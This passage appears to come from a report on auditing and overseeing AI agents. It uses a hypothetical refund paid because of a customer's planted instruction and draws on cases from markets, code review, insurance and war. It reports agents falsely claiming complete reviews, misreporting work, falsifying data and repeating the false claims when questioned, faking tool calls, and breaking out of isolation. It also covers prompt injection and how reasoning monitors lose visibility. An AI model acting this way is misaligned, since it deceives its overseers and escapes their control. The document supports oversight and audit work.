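| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Typical replies cited a wish to cover a range of fields, which was unrelated to the inserted sentence. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because it named the expected item, with a plausible reason, in 44% of its runs. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after every run.

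The auditor asks the refund agent the same kind of question, and "goodwill policy" is the same kind of answer. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that such an explanation is worth very little in a dispute, where people first want to know who authorised the transaction and within what limits.

### Agents that misreport their own actions

An agent's reports of what it did are easier to check than its reasons. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, sets of files to review and compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had read a single distinctive line of it.

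Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews the agent reported that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely reported a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all agent work. Still, a refund agent that writes "I checked this against the refund policy" may never have opened the policy.

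Some of what agents leave out is harmless. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,115 agent sessions and found that the agents' reports referred to 9.4% of their actions. The median session had 59 actions, and a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. Agents can also misreport work they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a new total of 14 instead of 10.

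*The Agent Knew* (2026) found that false reports increased when agents were given a general reminder to check their reports against the actions they had carried out before submitting them, although such a reminder is the obvious remedy.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 of the company's past coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, a category that includes exaggerated claims of success, in 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

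### The case for preserving written reasoning

Many of the researchers who know these results best still want developers to keep models reasoning in readable text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a technical argument for this. Today's language models process each token through a fixed number of layers. A result computed in a late layer can get back to an earlier layer only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Because models learn from human writing, people can usually understand that text.

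This argument covers only tasks too difficult for the model to do without writing. On easier tasks, models often reason in text but don't have to. Korbak and colleagues also accept that some of the relevant reasoning on a hard task may not appear in the text. They do cite successes, though, including the case of an agent that had fallen for a prompt injection and wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A statement like that would give an auditor of the $900 refund an excellent lead.

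Following an instruction to refund an order takes very little reasoning, so the agent could easily do it without writing anything revealing. If the agent instead split the refund into smaller ones to avoid the $200 limit, it would have more steps to plan and would be more likely to write some of them down.

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could lose this benefit by training models to reason more briefly, by rewarding reasoning that looks good, or by adopting designs in which models reason without text. In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that the reasoning of several leading models was still easy to follow and contained most of what a reader needed to reach the same answer.

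By September 2026 OpenAI had reported a "substantial decrease" in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed about its misbehaviour. The model could also do many more tasks with its written reasoning switched off, so Korbak and colleagues' argument now covers fewer tasks. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause the decline by directly grading the reasoning. The worst results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company judged the model better behaved overall than its predecessor. But OpenAI concluded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

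Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. They compare the output's probability after the model's actual reasoning with its average probability after other reasoning sampled for the same prompt. One experiment began with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it. A monitor reading only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before the training and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%.

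This would help auditors less than it helps monitors. A monitor can predict the payment perfectly from reasoning that ends "so I will refund $900 under the goodwill policy", but that reasoning still omits the planted instruction. Anwar and colleagues report that reasoning also became more faithful after their training, but the reward does not require the reasoning to state the true cause.

### When the provider shows only a summary

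The retailer may not be able to read the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, no setting returns the full reasoning of its Claude models. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes. By default, current Claude models return no reasoning text, only an encrypted copy that Anthropic's servers can decrypt. Some models may refuse if a developer instead asks them to write out their internal reasoning in the reply.

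An auditor who gets a summary is therefore reading one model's description of another model's text, and that text may also omit the cause of the payment. If the software company left the default in place, the auditor has only the final answer. Young's results suggest that an auditor loses important information without the reasoning. A rough keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and never in its final answers.

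Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse. Korbak and colleagues also caution that if users can see the reasoning, developers may come under pressure to train it to look safe, which would make it less informative. They don't recommend for or against showing it. A retailer that needs the evidence could ask for access to the full reasoning in disputes, or choose an open-weight model and store the reasoning itself.

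### Could an auditor treat the agent like a witness?

People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. A clerk could likewise sincerely cite the goodwill policy and be wrong about why they paid.

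It may still be possible to hold agents to account when their explanations are unfaithful. Courts and auditors have worked with unreliable witnesses for centuries by cross-examining them, looking for corroboration and punishing lies.

Cross-examination works less well on an agent than on a clerk. If a clerk's story changes between interviews, the auditor has reason to suspect a lie or a bad memory. But two copies of an agent may give different explanations because of ordinary sampling, or agree because they read the same context. A leading question can also put an answer into the agent's context, and further questions may not bring out the truth. OpenAI's system card describes a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and sometimes repeated the false claims when people asked about it afterwards. The auditor would learn more by changing the customer's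 message and rerunning the decision than by rephrasing the question.

The threat of punishment doesn't apply to the agent, since it has nothing to lose. Training is the nearest equivalent, but its effects are uncertain. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had rewarded an earlier model, o3, for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. Reports from the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews. Punishment can still influence the people involved. A manager who passes the goodwill explanation to a regulator has to answer for doing so, and therefore has good reason to check the explanation first.

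Auditors can use corroboration with agents almost exactly as they do with employees. American auditing standards don't accept an employee's word alone as evidence that a control works, and an auditor can apply the same rule to an agent. Smyth and colleagues essentially used corroboration when they compared what each agent claimed with what its tools recorded.

The comparison is useful only if the agent could not have written the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

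### What the goodwill explanation is worth

With an independent log, the auditor can use the agent's stated reasons as leads. If the reasoning mentions the planted instruction, the auditor should remove the instruction and rerun the agent. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the auditor has learned very little and should still test any suspicious text in the customer's message. The complaint in premise 3 that records do not show an agent's reasons is therefore largely right about the agent's written reasoning, but reruns can often find a cause that the reasoning omits.

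The goodwill explanation could also serve as a justification, whether or not it was the cause. Without knowing anything about the model's internal workings, the auditor can check whether the policy exists, covers late orders and allows a $900 payment. Here the justification fails, because the retailer requires a person to approve any refund above $200.

If the limit had been $1,000, the retailer might have been able to defend the payment as within its policy. But if it had also accepted goodwill as the cause, it might have rewritten the goodwill policy and left the agent just as vulnerable to the next customer who planted an instruction.

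## Oversight capacity when machines act faster than people review

People can use independent logs and reruns to find out what went wrong with the $900 refund once somebody has noticed the error. According to premise 4 of the argument about agents, agents act faster than people can review their actions, so often nobody will notice an error in time.

Oversight capacity is the number of decisions that people can properly review in a given time. If *n* people each need *m* minutes for a review, their capacity per hour is:

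*C* = 60*n* / *m*

A company can double its AI agents' output by paying for more computing, but it can increase its capacity to review that output only by hiring more reviewers or making each review quicker.

### How far five reviewers get

Suppose the retailer's agents take 1,200 actions an hour and a proper review of one action takes three minutes. One person can review 20 actions an hour, so reviewing every action would take 60 people. If the retailer has five reviewers, they can cover 100 actions an hour, or about 8%.

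If every action had to wait for approval, the queue would grow by 1,100 an hour. After eight hours it would hold 8,800 actions, and the five reviewers would need another 88 hours to clear it. The retailer therefore lets the agents act and has its reviewers check a random sample afterwards.

Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is faulty. The chance that an hour's 100 checks include at least one fault is:

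1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The reviewers have about a 9.5% chance of catching a fault in any given hour. On average they need 1,000 checks to find one, which takes about ten hours. In that time the agents take 12,000 actions, about 12 of them faulty.

The figure of 12 doesn't depend on how rare the faults are. Each faulty action has a one in 12 chance of being in the sample, so on average the agents commit 12 faults by the time a reviewer sees one. If only one action in 10,000 were faulty, reviewers would take about 100 hours to catch the first fault, but the average would still be 12. The retailer can lower that number only by reviewing a larger share of the actions. There is also about a 12% chance that the reviewers miss all of the first 24 faults.

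These calculations optimistically assume that reviewers recognise every fault they look at. But they also assume that every action needs a separate three-minute review, which is excessive for an order lookup. The $900 refund took six steps. If that is typical, 1,200 actions make up 200 cases. If someone could review a whole case in six minutes, full coverage would take 20 people instead of 60, which is still four times as many as the retailer has.

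### Checking the riskiest actions first

Most companies would choose at least some of their checks by risk. Suppose software marks 60 of the 1,200 actions each hour as high-risk, such as large refunds and changes to a customer's bank details, and these 60 contain three-quarters of the faults. Three reviewers can check all 60, and the other two have time to check 40 of the remaining 1,140 at random.

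| | 100 random checks | All 60 high-risk actions, plus 40 random checks of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all faults caught | 8% | 76% |
| Average time to the first catch among high-risk actions | 13 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time to the first catch among other actions | 40 hours | 95 hours |
| Average number of faults among other actions by then | 12 | 28 or 29 |

The same five people now catch about nine times as many faults, and the ones they catch are probably the most expensive. But a fault that the software rates as low-risk now lasts more than twice as long. If the software flags only refunds above $200, for example, an agent that pays five $180 refunds for one complaint stays in the low-risk group. An agent that wrongly refuses small refunds also stays in that group, because its refusals cost the retailer nothing and may never trigger a warning.

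The 40 random checks are worth keeping even though they catch very little, because without them the retailer could not find out if it had misjudged which actions are high-risk.

Neither approach helps much with harms visible only across many cases, such as a bias against customers with foreign names. A computer can quickly compare refusal rates between groups, but only if someone thinks to ask for the comparison.

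### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock markets have for decades used machines that act faster than their supervisors can. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program ran for about 45 minutes at Knight Capital, a firm that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The program turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

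Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares traded and had not retested the function. Nobody double-checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

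Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 e-mails about the error to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The trading system kept sending orders while engineers looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers fail in the same way.

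One person taking three minutes per review could have checked 15 trades in those 45 minutes. An automatic limit might have saved Knight, but a bigger review team would not have. The account did have a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The retailer made much the same mistake when it put its $200 limit in a prompt but did not enforce it in the payment tool.

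The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders before they reach the market if they exceed pre-set financial limits or appear to be erroneous or duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges of violating the rule, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under it.

### Four months to reconstruct an afternoon

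At Knight, the people in charge could not act in time. The market crash of 6 May 2010 showed how long it can take to work out what many machines did. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered.

Bart Chilton was a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. In *Crash Cart* (2010), he wrote that the May 6 flash crash had "no one culprit", but that an already nervous market went into shock when one firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It would therefore sell faster as trading volume rose, however far the price fell.

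The two regulators published preliminary findings within two weeks, but their final report is dated 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). SEC chair Mary Schapiro later said that dozens of economists, financial professionals and data specialists had needed four months to gather and process information about a few hours of trading (quoted in ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades*, 2012).

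They took so long mainly because each market kept its own records. In *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the SEC complained of having to "cobble together disparate data". Some records could not be matched because they had no detailed field in common, a problem that the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) also describes. An investigator joining the retailer's records to the fraud-score company's could have the same problem.

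In July 2012 the SEC (2012) ordered the exchanges to build a single audit trail covering every order, change, cancellation and trade in listed American shares and options. An SEC official told Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* that the proposal was largely ready when the crash happened, though people often describe the audit trail as a response to the crash.

The exchanges did not report the system as fully working until July 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 came to more than $248 million. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. The overrun was partly due to the volume of data, which reached 154 trillion events in 2024.

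*SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Randall, 2026) describes the SEC's November 2026 proposal to take over the audit trail and fund it with public money, while keeping most of the reporting duties. Earlier that year, amid complaints about privacy, the SEC had permanently ended the reporting of investors' personal details.

### What carries over to agents

Limits work well in markets partly because trades are alike. Every order has a price, a quantity and a named security, so a firm can write one rule that covers millions of orders. An AI support agent, by contrast, might pay a refund, change an address or tell a customer that a cake is safe for a child with a nut allergy. The last could do the most harm, but it has no dollar amount for a rule to check.

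Markets also have places that every order must pass through. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, and a regulator can tell all exchanges to keep records in the same form. Agents act through thousands of unrelated tools, and nobody can pause them all or make every company use the same fields. A common record of share trades took twelve years, even under one regulator with legal powers over everyone involved. A common record of agents' actions would probably take longer, unless it covered only a few kinds of action, such as payments.

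Other parts of the precedent apply more easily. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders that had entered it. The retailer could similarly compare refunds with customer orders, and this would work however the agent had reached its decision. Any company that sends its agents' errors to a shared inbox risks repeating Knight's mistake with its 97 e-mails, because an alert adds nothing to oversight unless a particular person is responsible for reading it and has the power to stop the system.

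### AI-written code and its reviewers

Software companies provide better evidence about varied work. Programmers usually propose a change to a program by submitting a pull request, which a colleague can review before the change goes in. Pull requests are as varied as an agent's actions, and many programmers now have AI write them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 to double completed pull requests per engineer using AI. Their data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months, with the monthly average rising from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per active developer. By the end, AI had written about 90% of them, according to the company's own labels.

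The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers took up much of the difference:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

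Human effort increased, although the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell. The total had tripled, so about two-thirds more pull requests than before received such a comment, but about nine times as many had no human review at all. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

This looks like the situation that premise 4 describes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers were letting in more bad code, that share should have risen. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

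One explanation is that much of the earlier human review had not been catching serious faults, so the retailer lost little by doing without it. Another is that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people may notice fewer problems when they read less of the code. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. They also studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and a bad code change is usually easier to reverse than a payment to a fraudster.

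Human review appears to decline elsewhere too, at least where people use many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI software projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of those from developers running fleets of agents. Only about half of these developers' pull requests had received such a review in early 2024, before they had agents, so agents can't explain the whole gap. The further fall suggests that agents widened it.

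### Limits, reversals and delays

Premise 4 is right that people cannot review every action of a fast agent, but they can still control it by deciding in advance what it may do. Moving the $200 limit into the payment tool takes one decision, which a person can spend an afternoon on, and the limit then applies to every payment however fast the agent works.

The retailer needs to cap total payments as well as each payment. Knight's losses came from millions of orders that added up to an enormous position, and the refund agent could likewise pay $150 to each of a thousand people who had copied the same trick. If the agents can pay out no more than $5,000 an hour without approval, and a manager has to look at the payments before the next hour's allowance is released, the trick can cost at most $5,000 before someone has a chance to see it. However, honest customers will have to wait when the cap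 is reached, perhaps in the week after Christmas.

Limits cover only what their designers thought of. Knight had a control on the prices of its orders, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the disaster. For actions without a price, such as the advice about nut allergies, the retailer could require the agent to pass that kind of question to a person instead of answering it, but only if the retailer had thought of the question first.

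Making actions reversible gives slow reviewers more time. Suppose the retailer holds every refund for 24 hours and has five reviewers on duty around the clock. They can make 2,400 random checks in that time, with about a 91% chance of finding at least one fault. If they find a planted instruction, they can search the log for similar messages and cancel any affected payments still on hold. This works best when the faults have a common cause, because reviewers would have to find twelve unrelated mistakes one by one.

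Exchanges can do something similar by canceling some clearly mistaken trades. After the 2010 crash, CME Group (2010), which runs a large futures exchange, called for uniform cancellation standards set in advance. When Knight's orders flooded the market two years later, such rules guided the exchanges, according to the *Chairman Schapiro Statement on Knight Capital Group Trading Issue*, and new circuit breakers halted trading in individual shares whose prices had moved sharply. Schapiro thought that these measures had limited the effect on the market, but Knight still had to bear its loss.

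Even a very short delay can help. During the 2010 crash, an automatic mechanism paused trading for five seconds in the futures contract at the centre of the fall. CME Group says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders, and that this led to the recovery. The exchange has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the example does show that a delay helps only if someone is ready to use it. A delay on a $900 refund would have to last long enough for a manager to read the case, which could be an hour or a night.

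A delay does not add oversight capacity. If the retailer's rules send 120 actions an hour to reviewers who can handle 100, the queue grows by 20 an hour however long customers are willing to wait. Delays are useful for moving reviews from a busy hour to a quiet one, and for actions that are rare and expensive. They are a bad idea when waiting is dangerous, such as when an agent is trying to block payments from a stolen card.

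### Who answers for an automated reviewer?

The remaining reply to premise 4 is to have software review the agents, since it can keep up with them and reduce the number of actions people must check. Suppose an automated reviewer examines all 1,200 actions an hour, catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the sound actions. It would pass about 25 actions an hour to the retailer's staff, who can review 100. If it wrongly flagged 10%, it would pass on about 121, and the staff would fall behind again. Even at the 2% rate, only about one in 23 flagged actions would be faulty, so the staff would spend most of their review time checking sound actions.

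Programmers already work like this to some extent. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. But 89% also checked whether AI's comments on pull requests were valid, which is extra work. The survey doesn't support the idea that automated review removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. This may be partly because the developers with the most to review are the ones who turn to AI for help.

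The automated reviewer will eventually approve a payment it should have stopped. Like the refund agent, it can't be held accountable for the mistake because it has nothing to lose. Unless someone else is accountable, the retailer has only added another machine to the process.

The market access rule suggests an answer by making a broker responsible for its automated controls and requiring its chief executive to certify every year that they comply with the rule. When the SEC pursued Knight, it asked why the firm had no second check on the installation and no limit that could stop the orders, rather than concentrating on the technician who missed a server. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a named executive who decides which actions the automated reviewer may approve alone and can withdraw that permission. Similarly, He and colleagues advise software companies to decide in advance which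 changes can go in without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

It would be unfair to expect that executive to explain every wrong approval. If tests had shown that the reviewer misses one fault in ten, and the executive accepted that rate for refunds under $200, the board can ask whether that was sensible. If nobody had measured the rate, the board can ask why not. The reviewer's supplier may also owe the retailer an explanation under their contract, especially if it advertised a better rate. If the same company supplies both the agent and its reviewer, the retailer should want test results from someone else.

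Measuring the rate takes some effort because the reviewer's mistakes are rare and hidden among its correct approvals. In the example, it misses about one fault every eight hours. If the staff used their 75 spare reviews an hour to check its approvals at random, they would need about 130 hours on average to find a single miss. Testing the reviewer on a large set of cases with known answers is much quicker. The retailer can run this test before relying on the reviewer and again whenever the agent or the reviewer changes.

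An executive can sign a certificate without anyone having done this work. Knight's chief executive had signed one five months before the disaster. It stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, and the SEC found it defective. The chief executive had not noticed the difference, and had relied on a report containing certifications from eight senior employees, who all believed that the firm complied. The compliance department had listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it had not considered what would happen if the system that sent out the orders malfunctioned.

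## When human approval counts as oversight

The retailer could have a person, rather than an automated reviewer, approve every refund above $200 before the agent pays it. Many laws and company policies use this remedy for fast machines. It puts someone's name on the decision, but if that person clicks "approve" without reading the case, the customer's planted instruction works as well as before.

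### What a reviewer needs

To review the $900 refund properly, a clerk needs to see the customer's message, because the agent's summary might leave out the planted instruction. The clerk also needs time to read the message, enough training to recognise a trick, and the authority to stop the payment. Even then, a clerk who expects trouble for refusing, such as a missed target or a poor appraisal, may approve the refund anyway.

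Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page mostly covers how providers must design a system so that people can oversee it. Article 26(2) covers the people whom deployers choose to oversee the system. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises the test for these people as competence, training and authority.

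| What the reviewer needs | What the AI Act says |
|---|---|
| Information | Overseers must be able to monitor the system and interpret its output correctly |
| Time | Nothing explicit |
| Competence | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and deployers must choose competent, trained people |
| Authority to refuse | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system |
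| No penalty for refusing | Nothing explicit |

Article 26(2) also entitles overseers to "necessary support", which a court could read as including enough time. The text offers a weaker basis for protecting them from a manager who punishes refusals.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weak protection, since a tired clerk may know about automation bias and still click "approve". The requirement is hard to enforce as well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for when overseers recognise automation bias, or for when oversight is "effective".

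The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes three roles for a person. Someone "in the loop" approves every decision, someone "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. The paper recommends choosing among these roles according to the stakes. The retailer could have a clerk approve large refunds, a supervisor respond to alerts about the rest, and a manager study the monthly totals, though the manager would learn of individual mistakes late.

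Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person helps most if the two work separately. If both look at the same misleading record, they may make the same mistake.

### Can people do the job?

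In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these algorithms. Green found that legislators often considered an algorithm acceptable because people would oversee it, without checking whether people could. The evidence suggested that they usually could not. When they can't, the policy does harm by reducing scrutiny of a faulty algorithm without fixing it. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit their case to public review.

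Later research mostly supports this worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias when people make decisions with AI, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

Giving reviewers more information does not always help. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which an AI's explanations made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw its explanations than when they saw only its answer and confidence. A clerk who reads that the agent is paying "under the goodwill policy" might therefore be more likely to approve the payment than one who sees only the amount.

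*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually right. None of the help the researchers tried improved accuracy overall. In the first study, people did better on the questions the AI had got wrong if they saw arguments for both possible answers. In the second, people searched online and became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Giving reviewers more time may not help if they use it to look for support for the AI's answer.

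Some changes reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to decide before they saw it. Explanations also helped when checking the AI's work was easy compared with doing the task alone. To use both findings, the retailer could show the clerk the customer's message and the refund policy, ask for a decision, and only then show the agent's recommendation. This would be slower, and the clerk would do much of the work that the retailer bought the agent to do.

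### How often people approve an agent's actions

The most detailed figures on approvals of agents' actions come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's programming agent, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands, and users approved 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so users may have read the requests and still approved nearly all of them. But when Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, users rejected 39% of the plans.

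A programmer may reject a plan simply because they want something different, not because it is dangerous. Still, the contrast suggests that people review one substantial question more carefully than a hundred small ones. At some point, 62% had also tried to avoid the small questions by switching off the permission checks or telling Claude to stop asking about commands.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and approved or refused the agent's commands. They knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

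The testers caught only six commands that the software missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but it would have interrupted everybody throughout the day.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. The company also doesn't report how often the testers or the software refused a safe command, and a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* argues that a test should measure whether people leave correct output alone as well as whether they catch errors. Even with a large allowance for these problems, the testers performed poorly. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes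 changes to live systems themselves.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022 through a system called PxDx. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. The software compared each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any pair that was not on Cigna's list. Former employees said doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

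One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours' work.

Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer finally read his medical record and decided that the test was justified, seven months after he had taken it. According to a lawsuit described in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. That figure is weak evidence about the other denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Cigna had expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

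Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx was simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. The company used it for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients had received treatment, and PxDx denials made up less than 1% of its claims. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a class action over the system, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

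The court has dismissed one of the patients' three claims and allowed two to continue, but it has not decided whether the reviews were adequate. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, proposes a timetable under which they would still be arguing in March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action.

Part of Cigna's defence is reasonable. If a coverage rule is sound and the software applies it correctly, having a doctor spend ten minutes on each claim may add little. Cigna could then defend the rule, and the people who wrote it could explain why it covers a vitamin D test for some diagnoses and not others. But many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds, and a patient who gets a denial letter signed by a doctor will assume that the doctor considered their case. If the former employees are right, the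 signature made denials based on a general rule look like individual medical judgments.

A Cigna doctor who took more time over cases could get into trouble. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who reviewed cases prepared by nurses in a process separate from PxDx. She found that one nurse had entered a mother's name instead of her newborn baby's, and that another had recommended refusing a neck scan when the patient's injury was to the hip. Day worked more slowly than many colleagues. In 2020 Cigna put her on a plan that required a higher productivity score and warned that she could lose her job if she didn't reach it.

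Cigna called Day a "disgruntled former employee". It said that it did not allow doctors to rubber-stamp denials, that it did not tie their pay to speed, and that the plan was meant to help her meet basic standards. Day had the training and authority to disagree with a nurse, but she thought that using them properly put her job at risk. An overseer in her position could meet every explicit requirement in the AI Act.

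### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System. The software combines intelligence and helps officers choose and plan strikes. One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ.

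A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Teams could still have reviewed them properly, because many can work at once and may have prepared some targets in advance. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

The better-documented failure at Minab was outdated intelligence. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the school stood on what had been part of a military base, and that the intelligence record had not been updated to reflect the change. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the military missed the note because its systems were not connected. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school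 strike*, reviewers with the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the target was military.

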